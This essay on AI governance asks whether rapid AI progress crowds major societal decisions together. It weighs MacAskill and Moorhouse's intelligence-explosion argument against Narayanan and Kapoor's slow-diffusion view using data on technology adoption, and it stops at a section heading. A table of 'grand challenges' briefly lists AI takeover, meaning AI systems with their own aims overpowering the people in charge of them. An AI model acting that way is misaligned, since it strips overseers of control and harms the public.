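# Does fast AI progress force societies to make their big decisions fast?

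## What it means for a decision to be forced

People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how quickly societies have to respond to it. AI systems have gained abilities fast since the early 2020s, and if that continues, technical progress that would once have taken decades may happen in a few years. Some writers infer that governments, professions and voters will have to settle many important questions in those same years, such as who may hold a model that can help design a pathogen, or how a country should support people who lose their jobs to machines. Others reject this inference because they think a new ability changes little until people use it, and that adoption is slow. An older idea is that people can decline a technology that is available to them.

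People who agree that AI will improve very fast can still disagree about how soon societies must make the resulting decisions. That depends on the steps between a new AI ability and its effects, and on what happens if nobody decides.

### From invention to diffusion

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and RAND's researchers checked, distinguishes three dates for AI's arrival, though much discussion assumes only one. First, some system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. Then companies and other users work it into common products and routines. Finally, the effects show up in productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist might predict artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable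 work as well as people can) by 2030, while an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because they are predicting different events.

AI researchers seem to keep the dates apart. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Some of that gap comes from how the survey worded its questions, but wording alone can't easily explain 69 years. The difference also matters in practice. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. Here, "capability arrival" means the earliest date, when some AI system anywhere can first do a given thing, even if only its developer can use it.

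Several steps lie between the arrival of an AI capability and its effects, and different people control each one. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes four steps, drawn from the study of how innovations spread. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that extend what AI can do. Innovation here means developing products that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, including the changes that firms, professions and public bodies make to use the technology. A reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell gives an example from legal practice. Training the next version of a language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation,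 and getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

Very few people have a say at the invention stage. The developer decides whether to train a system, and a state can set conditions on that if it knows what is going on. Once a trained model exists, the developer still chooses what to release and to whom. For example, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but makes organisations apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model. Buyers decide on adoption. A law firm can turn down the research tool or allow it only for some work. At the diffusion stage, decisions fall to people in courts, bar associations and legislatures, who have to rewrite rules and can seldom do so alone.

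Deployment means putting a system to real use, inside or outside the company that built it, and it can come very early in this sequence. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns against mistaking deployment for diffusion. A company can make a new ability available to hundreds of millions of users almost at once, but how many of them use it, for how long and for what remains an open question. Narayanan and Kapoor do concede a change from earlier technologies. People who bought dial-up internet in the 1990s had often waited years for PC prices to fall, and had picked up some practice at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. New AI abilities reach users without that delay, so people have to consider straight away whether to use them, and not using AI becomes something of an active choice. Most of these decisions are small, though, and a user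 who gets one wrong can usually change course the next week.

### Deadlines and lost options

An early version of the idea that putting off a choice can itself be a choice appears in William James's *The Will to Believe* (1896), which defends the right to hold a religious belief that evidence cannot settle. James called an option forced when a person cannot avoid taking one of the alternatives, as with accepting a given truth or going without it. Going out with or without an umbrella is an avoidable option, since a person can stay at home. James also called some options momentous, such as a place on the explorer Nansen's North Pole expedition, because anyone who declined would probably never get a similar chance. An option is trivial if the chance will recur, if little is at stake, or if one can reverse the decision later.

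James's opponents advised waiting for sufficient evidence. He replied with the example of a man who keeps putting off proposing to a woman because he isn't sure she will turn out to be an angel. The man loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

For public decisions, James's test of what is forced is too easy to pass. A parliament that has not banned a product has allowed it for today, so in this weak sense every open question is forced every day. The urgent cases are those where the same choice will not be available later, which James discussed as part of what makes a choice momentous. In the sense that matters for AI policy, a forced decision is therefore one with a deadline, after which failing to decide removes an option. Anyone who claims that a decision is forced should be able to name the deadline and the option that would be lost.

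The release of an open-weight model is a clear example. Anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, so the developer cannot undo the release. Before the release, a government can require safeguards, delay publication, or forbid it. Afterwards, it can punish particular uses, but it can no longer restrict the model to its developer.

James's hesitant suitor loses his chance because he puts off proposing indefinitely. A week's delay would probably not hurt his chances, unless a rival plans to propose on Sunday, in which case the rival has set the deadline. Nansen likewise set the deadline for joining his expedition by choosing when to sail. Some deadlines in AI policy also come from what a competitor is about to do, and a competitor can sometimes agree to wait.

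A decision is postponable if people can leave it open for years with only bearable harm and still have the main options available. A tenant whose right to renew a lease lapses on 30 June faces a forced decision about the lease, but can postpone choosing a colour for the kitchen. Some decisions are harder to classify because no option disappears on a particular day, but waiting does a little more harm each year. Calling that harm bearable involves a judgement about who bears it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the policymaker's version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave a society open to serious harm.

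An interim rule, a temporary or reversible measure that keeps a question open until people can settle it, sometimes eases the dilemma. If the landlord grants three more months, the tenant keeps the flat and gains time to think. But the tenant still has to ask for the extension before 30 June, so the deadline remains, with a smaller decision due by it.

### Possession and spread

Some decisions are triggered by possession, meaning that they become pressing once a few actors, or even one, hold a capability. If a stranger has a copy of a family's front-door key, the family has to decide what to do about the lock that day, even if only one copy exists. Other decisions are triggered by spread, and become pressing only once the capability is in wide use. A street where two households own cars needs no parking rule. When every household owns two, the residents have to choose between permits, meters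 and putting up with daily quarrels, but they will have had years to see the shortage coming.

Sarma and colleagues divide AI policies in much the same way. They argue that a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it, so governments need to be able to test such systems before deployment. Policies on jobs and education can respond to changes in measures such as layoffs, wages and productivity.

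The RAND report qualifies both halves of this. How much a new offensive capability matters depends partly on the practical barriers to using it, so possession alone does not determine how urgent the decision is. A state cannot set up retraining programmes or better unemployment insurance in the month the layoffs come, because the legislation and administration take years. It may therefore need to prepare for a decision triggered by spread well before any spread has happened.

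A capability may also stay in the hands of a few companies only briefly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models of any kind by a year or less. A government that wants to act while only a handful of companies have a capability may have about that long, at least for the abilities that benchmarks measure.

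### Two clocks

Imagine two clocks, one for capability arrivals and one for the dates at which decisions fall due. Take four capabilities that at the old pace would have arrived ten years apart, and let progress speed up tenfold, so that they arrive one year apart. Suppose also that each needs its own stretch of years to come into wide use, and that those stretches stay as long as they were. With invented figures, the timeline looks like this:

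| Capability | Arrives, old pace | Arrives, tenfold pace | Years from arrival to wide use | Wide use, old pace | Wide use, tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | year 0 | year 0 | 15 | year 15 | year 15 |
| B | year 10 | year 1 | 30 | year 40 | year 31 |
| C | year 20 | year 2 | 5 | year 25 | year 7 |
| D | year 30 | year 3 | 20 | year 50 | year 23 |

The capabilities now arrive within three years instead of thirty. Decisions triggered by possession come up as the capabilities arrive, so they crowd together, while a legislature has the same number of sitting days as before. Decisions triggered by spread fall due between year 7 and year 31, a span of 24 years instead of 35. A tenfold speedup in arrivals therefore shortens that span by only about a third.

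The timing of decisions depends heavily on how many years each capability takes to reach wide use. If every capability took exactly twenty, wide use would come in years 20, 21, 22 and 23, and the decisions would be just as crowded as the arrivals, only later. A uniform delay gives societies time to prepare but doesn't spread the decisions out. That requires delays to differ between fields. It is also a contestable assumption that delays will stay as long as they were in the past. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable systems could shorten them by helping with their own deployment.

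### How fast capabilities are growing

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own, complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, according to judges. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This more than sixteenfold increase in thirteen months looks so large partly because the starting figure was so small, but going from one project in forty to about two in five is still a big change. It does not make the system a dependable colleague. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test from the same month in which Kelly Hong tried Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee.

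Another measure of the speed of AI progress is how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology for about 30 cents a question. Just under eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fall fastest soon after a level of performance is first reached, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is under fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and that their figures are not exact.

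The Remote Labor Index is evidence of when capabilities arrive, since it tracks the best that any tested system can do. The price is evidence of how long only a few can afford a capability. If the price falls 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 when a system can first do it costs about $77 a year later and $6 the year after that. Neither the index nor the price measures how much AI is used.

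There are three competing views of what growth this fast means for decisions. The crowding argument is that rapid growth in capabilities packs many consequential decisions into the same few years. Some of its proponents expect a century of technical progress within a decade. The slow-diffusion view is that capabilities change the world only as people put them to use, and that limits on speed at every stage will spread most of the decisions over decades. The refusal view is that companies, professions and states can choose not to use, release or build a system even when they could, so they need not let the date of its arrival set their timetable.

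## The case that decisions will crowd together

The crowding argument appears in its fullest form in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to bring about a century's worth of technical progress in less than ten years. They reason that a century of progress brings a century's worth of hard choices. People would have to make those choices within the decade, with brains, parliaments and courts that work no faster than before. The argument has six steps:

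1. AI systems come to do as much research-relevant thinking as all human researchers put together. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this likely within two decades and possible well within one.
2. From then on, the world's total research effort grows several-fold a year, instead of by about 4%.
3. The extra effort speeds up technical progress at least tenfold, even after allowing for diminishing returns.
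4. New technologies raise decisions that matter a great deal and are hard to reverse, so these decisions also arrive in quick succession.
5. Human deliberation and human institutions do not speed up to match.
6. Societies therefore have to make many weighty decisions fast, without the long deliberation and the trial and error they usually rely on.

A growth model backs the claims about research and technology. For the claims about decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely mostly on historical comparison.

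### From research effort to technical progress

In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of it did about ten times as much work, at a given level of ability, as a year earlier. Together, these trends increase the amount of thinking AI systems can do about 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to the world's total research while AI contributes a small share of it, but accounts for most of the total's growth once AI contributes half.

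Adding researchers does not speed up progress in proportion. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse take an equation from growth economics:

g = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S is research effort, α is a constant, and A is the current level of technology. Economists measure A by productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital.

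The two exponents stand for two kinds of diminishing returns. Lambda (λ) covers "stepping on toes", where people who do research at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times faster. Beta (β) covers "fishing out", where people find the easy ideas first, so the remaining ones take more work. With β at 2.4, keeping progress at the same rate takes about nine times as much research effort each time technology doubles. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed the 0.75 and estimated the 2.4 from data for 1930 to 2015.

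When research effort grows steadily, technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times that of effort. With λ at 0.75, β at 2.4 and effort growing 4% a year, technology grows 1.25% a year, the model's normal pace. A century at that pace multiplies productivity by about three and a half. To fit that century into a decade, technology has to grow ten times as fast, at 12.5% a year. Research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. In total, research effort must increase about 620-fold.

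Nobody can multiply the world's research effort by 21.5 overnight, so a realistic path starts below that level and has to finish above it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to grow by around 100% a year, or roughly a thousandfold over the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case assumes that power shortages have stopped companies from training larger models by the time AI matches human researchers, and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Each year, better algorithms still make models 2.5 times as efficient, and the computing power for running them doubles. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times over the decade. They calculate that productivity would rise about fiftyfold, which would take more than 300 years at the normal pace.

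In MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive case, AI improves AI in a self-sustaining loop and research effort grows 25-fold a year. They gave such a loop roughly even odds. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues have since roughly estimated its strength in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In their model, the loop sustains itself if one extra point on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, about the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which Claude models gained about 16 points. That is 9% a point, below the 15% threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated. They also think the effect has been growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case doesn't depend on the loop.

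A bigger doubt is whether the equation holds outside the range of the data behind it. Those data cover decades in which the effective number of researchers rose roughly twentyfold, but the conservative case applies the same exponents to a ten-millionfold rise.

### Experiments and equipment

Thinking is only part of research. Someone also has to build the telescope, grow the cells, and wait to see whether patients in a drug trial get better, which a million extra theorists won't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, but think it wouldn't be enough to prevent a century's worth of progress in a decade.

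MacAskill and Moorhouse reply in part that abundant thinking would let researchers learn more from each experiment. If laboratory time is scarce, it makes sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. High returns would also draw money into laboratories, and people could run more experiments under AI direction until robots took over the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems doing research to have strengths that no human has, such as expertise in many fields at once. Some delays, such as research taking a few extra years to produce results, would postpone the fast decade but not prevent it.

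In their notes, MacAskill and Moorhouse also quantify the objection. If thinking makes up 70% of the input to research, and laboratories and equipment do not grow at all, the initial jump in thinking has to be about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and the growth after it about 57% a year instead of 40%. Together, these amount to a roughly 7,400-fold increase over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a required increase of 10,000-fold, which is one-thousandth of the increase in the conservative case.

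The margin is much smaller in a less favorable version of the model, in which AI researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel and are left almost entirely with experiments that have to run one after another. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount. A ten-million-fold increase brings the growth of technology to 19.6% a year, compared with the 15% that this version needs for a tenfold speedup. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case then "no longer seems clear", especially since this version leaves out the fishing-out effect. The case is a little weaker still, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort rises steadily, growth averages nearer 11% over the ten years, which would still produce an extraordinary amount of progress, about seventy years' worth.

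MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that a century of overall progress could include none in medicine or particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology advanced far enough. This supports the claim about technology more than the claim about decisions, because societies make decisions about particular technologies. A decade with a hundred years of progress in mathematics and ten in medicine would raise some urgent questions, about code-breaking for instance, but few like those that the contraceptive pill or the atomic bomb raised. Cunningham and colleagues think such unevenness is likely in the near term. They expect AI progress to accelerate first on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as software, games and mathematics, while progress in messier fields could stay slow.

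### Asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century in a decade by replaying the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis, which took thirteen days in 1962, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

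Decisions crowd together when technology speeds up and people do not, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. If thought, speech and paperwork also ran ten times faster, the same history would just take a tenth of the time. They compare asymmetric acceleration to living through the real century, with every invention on its real date, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

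Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill considered whether members of Congress could work in shifts around the clock. He thought this would fall far short of what was needed, and that Congress would probably take too long to agree to it. Officials could also use AI advice, but he expects governments to adopt it later than companies because of rules on data privacy and procurement.

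The replay overstates the case in one respect, because it speeds up events as well as inventions. Much of the thirteen days in 1962 went on ships crossing the Atlantic, messages passing between Washington and Moscow, and advisers arguing with one another. Faster progress in physics would not have shortened any of that. If only invention sped up, Kennedy would still have about thirteen days to decide, rather than 20 minutes. He would still face a serious problem, because he would have much less experience of nuclear weapons and perhaps several other new weapons arriving in the same year.

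Asymmetry can also work in a government's favour. The slow human processes that delay its response also delay many of the developments it has to respond to. MacAskill gives the example of new drugs. AI might invent thousands of them, but each would still need human trials and a regulator's approval before a health service had to decide whether to pay for it.

### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for the developments that would raise the weightiest decisions. They list ten:

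| Challenge | What could raise a decision |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with aims of their own become able to overpower the people in charge of them |
| Highly destructive technologies | States or groups can make engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones or far larger nuclear arsenals |
| Concentration of power | A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys every order |
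| Value lock-in | A regime uses AI to keep its own values in force indefinitely |
| AI agents and digital minds | AI agents cause harm for which nobody is clearly liable, or AI systems may have a claim to rights |
| Space governance | One country or company claims resources beyond Earth before others can |
| New competitive pressures | Rivals cut back on safety to keep up with one another |
| Epistemic disruption | AI persuades people of falsehoods, or makes them distrust every argument |
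| Abundance | AI creates great wealth, which a few people may keep or many may share |
| Unknown unknowns | Technologies and ideas appear that nobody has yet imagined |

Many of these questions are not about AI itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them with the problems of the Industrial Revolution, most of which were not about steam engines. They argue that an intelligence explosion would bring forward problems that now look remote. A government that expected to think about property rights on asteroids in the 2090s might have to do so in the 2030s. But even MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think everything on the list is urgent now, and they would leave some of it to more capable AI later.

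### A treaty that takes five years

International agreements show most clearly how asymmetric acceleration could cause trouble. Suppose states need five years to negotiate a treaty on a new kind of weapon, and technology moves ten times faster than it used to. During the talks, technology would advance as far as it once did in fifty years. It would be as if diplomats began negotiating limits on biplanes in 1925 and signed the treaty in a world with the ballistic missiles and spy satellites of 1975. For technology to change no more during the talks than it used to, states would have to finish in six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligent assistance would necessarily make such negotiations much faster, so they want work on some agreements to begin years before the problem arises.

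An outdated treaty isn't always too late, however. It is too late if some state has already done what the treaty would forbid. Suppose a treaty against building a new weapon in large numbers takes five years, and that at the old pace of technology, states would start doing so twenty years after the weapon's invention. If technology moves ten times faster and this interval shrinks tenfold too, they start after two years, so diplomats would have to open talks three years before the invention to finish in time. But the interval may depend on factories, trained crews and defence budgets, and so stay at twenty years despite the faster technology. Diplomats who open talks on the day of the invention would then finish with fifteen years to spare.

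### The missing premise

The growth equation is consistent with both versions, because it relates research effort to technology and has no term for the date on which an option disappears. The argument from fast progress to crowded decisions therefore needs a further premise that, for many major decisions, the main options close soon after the capability arrives, and neither existing rules nor an acceptable delay would keep them open.

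MacAskill and Moorhouse do not set this out as a separate step, but parts of their paper support it. In some of the grand challenges, whoever moves first closes the option for everyone else. A group that uses AI to seize control of a state, or a company that occupies the best sites in space, sets everyone else's deadline when it acts. MacAskill and Moorhouse also predict an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots, and industrial output doubles every few years or even months. The factories in the treaty example would then speed up too, and the twenty years would shrink. They concede that the start would be fairly gradual, since people would have to help build the first capable robots. So for weapons and other physical technologies, the premise often depends on industry speeding up as well as research.

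Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, also suggest that regulators, courts, democratic procedures and infrastructure might lag behind if AI capabilities accelerated rapidly. Political elites might use a temporary surge of power to capture institutions, and companies with only slightly different technical skill could end up with very unequal power. These are reasons to expect some options to close early, because people who have captured a regulator are unlikely to give it up after the legislature has deliberated. But Cunningham and colleagues offer them as conjectures, and their mathematical model doesn't include institutions.

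They also think the cost of adjusting to a new technology plausibly rises with the speed of change. They mention the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports that put many American factory workers out of work in the 2000s. An industry that shrinks over thirty years can do much of it through retirement, while one that shrinks in five has to lay people off. Those layoffs would make a decision about, say, unemployment insurance harder to postpone. But the spread of the technology would still be what triggers the decision. American factories lost business when Chinese goods reached the shops, and the date when Chinese firms first became able to make them mattered much less.

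Even if institutions do lag, they may not have failed to make a decision they needed to make. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares the time between important changes in the AI systems people use with the time it takes to assess such a change and respond adequately. It points out that safeguards may be adequate even when changes come faster than responses. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, as a speed limit already covers faster cars, or someone may be able to hold back deployment until a response is ready. The number of new decisions therefore need not grow in proportion to the number of new capabilities.

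Aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all acquired standards and regulators. Sienicki and Sienicki take this as evidence that institutions can improve, but not that they will improve enough in any particular case. A regulator that keeps pace with technology may still be inadequate if it was too weak to begin with. Existing rules also offer little help with some of the grand challenges, such as the legal standing of AI systems, because hardly any rules cover them.

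The argument that decisions will crowd together leaves room for delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a century's worth of progress in a decade only if nobody agrees to slow AI down. In an online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a co-author agreed that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable and that people can influence it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expected the pace to be too fast and recommended slowing it.

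But while a company can postpone its own product and a state can refuse a licence at home, neither can easily stop a rival abroad. Where a government does have the power to delay, it can pass one law that forbids the release of any powerful system until an agency has tested it, instead of holding dozens of separate emergency votes. The agency can then take as long over each system as the tests require, though the legislature would still have to pass the law before the first dangerous release.

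## The case that slow adoption spreads decisions out

The argument that decisions will crowd together depends on options closing soon after a new AI capability arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give reasons to think that most options stay open much longer. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform economies and societies about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually, over decades.

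*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published five months later, summarizes the argument. AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. Whoever controls a step between development and deployment can influence the outcome. Policymakers can therefore worry less about how fast capabilities grow and focus more on how people use them.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict gradual effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. Readers often mistake it for a prediction that AI will soon stop improving. Interest in their essay surged in 2025 when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, which the two found strange. In November 2025 they signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the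 people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark that the leading developers were citing at the time of the statement.

The essay is also partly a recommendation, because Narayanan and Kapoor think that many of the limits on AI's power both do and should lie outside the AI system. If a hospital requires a doctor to approve every prescription, that rule still applies when a model gets better at medicine, but the hospital can drop it. The gradual pace they predict therefore depends partly on people keeping such limits in place.

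### A speed limit at each stage

Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that adoption follows a different logic from advances in capabilities. Adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations work out new ways of doing business. He and Kapoor find limits on speed at all four stages from a new method to its wide use: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion.

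Inventing better methods takes knowledge that developers can't always download. Firms keep some of it as trade secrets, and much of the rest is in employees' heads. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argued that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. New knowledge about people comes even more slowly, because someone has to test each drug or economic policy on them. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that both of the essay's authors reviewed, quotes their view that societies probably won't let developers scale up such experiments rapidly, and shouldn't.

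At the innovation stage, developers have to turn something that usually works into a product people can rely on. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human in history after about three hours of training. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because each round of the loop takes place on real roads, where a mistake can kill someone.

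When mistakes can do serious harm, buyers hold back too. Many organisations that predict people's risks still use statistical techniques that are decades old, although researchers have long had more powerful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to predict how a complex model will behave outside tests. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed highly accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. This gives other hospitals good reason to be careful, but it also shows that safety concerns don't always delay adoption, since hospitals were already using the tool when its weaknesses were discovered.

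Diffusion is often the slowest stage, because organisations and laws have to change as well as individual habits. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the cost of not modernising it is enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that users change their habits slowly but predictably, while nobody can predict when a rigid institution will reform. A more capable model would not speed up institutional reform much.

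They also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that weren't causing the delay. Earlier technology already made those parts quick, and the other parts are slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. If a planning office can draft its report in a minute instead of a day, but the law gives residents eight weeks to object, the applicant hardly notices the difference. In some fields, competition cancels the gain. Two law firms with the same drafting tool can send each other ten times as many documents, so the case takes as long as before.

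### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The best-known precedent is the arrival of electric power in factories. The economist Paul David wrote about it in *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), when computers had spread without much visible effect on productivity. He stressed that comparing such technologies requires a long time frame.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories worked before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting and belts, which workers had to oil and tighten.

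Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. They initially replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. This brought some advantages, such as drawing power from a dam upriver, but the factory was otherwise much the same. For plants that needed a lot of power, steam was often still cheaper.

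The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work passed between them. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that the building no longer had to support heavy shafts, so it could spread out and let in light and air, and that workers could set their own pace. But all this meant rebuilding the factory. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David explaining the delay: owners could not profitably replace plants that still worked. At the turn of the century, steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power for driving machinery. Electric motors supplied 78% by 1929, some 45 years after they were first used in a factory.

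This history supports the idea that slow adoption spreads decisions out. Nobody had to decide in 1883 how American industry should use electricity. An owner could wait until the old plant wore out, and plants wore out in different years. Industries also adopted electricity at different times. Printing and textiles were early because they needed cleanliness and steady speeds. In 1889, printing and publishing had more than a quarter of all the electric motor capacity in manufacturing.

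The effects on productivity were much less evenly spread. By Devine's figures, output per hour worked in American manufacturing rose 87% in the forty years to 1919, then 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital had halved by 1919, then rose by about half in ten years. Electricity was surely not the only cause, but Devine thinks it was an important one. Someone who had watched the first 35 years of factory electrification would have had little warning of the faster productivity growth of the 1920s. Even when adoption is slow, many of the large effects can arrive close together after decades of delay.

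AI may also fit into existing workplaces more easily than electric motors did. Newman suggests that AI could adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies required people to restructure the job around them. A law firm has no line shafts to remove, but it has partners, fee arrangements and rules about who may sign a document, and unlike machinery, these don't come due for replacement. The firm could therefore change more slowly than a textile mill. It could also change faster, since it has no machinery to rebuild once a competitor shows that a different arrangement is more profitable.

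### How long countries have taken

Factory electrification is one case in one country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn had to infer most of the adoption dates. Their model predicts that the use of a technology grows steeply when it first reaches a country, and more slowly as time passes. A country where use is still climbing steeply therefore probably started later than one where it has levelled off. They fitted the model to American data, which they trusted most, and used the resulting curve to estimate starting dates elsewhere. For steam and motor ships, the estimates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Counting from the first American steamboat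 patent in 1788, the estimated lag was 25 years in the United States and 171 in Nigeria.

These estimates are rough. In an earlier draft (2008), which put the average lag at 47 years instead of 45, Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of their estimates for implying that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. The median lag among the rest was 35 years, well below the 47-year average, because a few very long delays pull the average up.

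The 45-year average measures how long a technology takes to reach a country, not how long it then takes to spread through that country's firms and public bodies. In a country where people already use AI, only the spread remains, and the average can't be used to forecast how long that will take.

The lags have also shortened. In the 2008 draft, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster on average. Lags had been shrinking for two centuries, so computers and recent globalisation can't be the whole explanation. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend can't continue forever. At that rate, a 14-year lag would shrink to nothing in about 33 years.

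Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the UN's intellectual property agency, extended the method to 31 technologies, including some recent ones. The overall average was 41 years, but the range was enormous:

| Technology | Starting point for the lag | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
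| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954, first silicon solar cell | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973, prototype | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001, public launch | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009, commercial launch | 2 |

Some of the apparent speedup comes from the choice of starting point. Fink and colleagues count solar power from a cell at Bell Labs, but 4G from the day a commercial network opened in Norway, after engineers had finished most of the development. They also measure 3G and 4G by how many people live within reach of a network, so the two-year figure is the time it took to put up the masts. People may have taken longer to do anything new with their phones. The lag for large language models also depends heavily on whether it is counted from 2017, when researchers published the design behind them, or from the launch of ChatGPT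 in 2022.

Adoption delays spread decisions out only if they are unequal, so their variation matters more than their average for the timing of decisions. In the 2008 draft, differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18%. This is evidence that technologies such as ships and personal computers spread at very different speeds, but it is weaker evidence about the many uses of a single technology such as AI. A closer parallel for those uses is factory electrification, which started early in printing and textiles.

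### Why organisations don't dissolve into software

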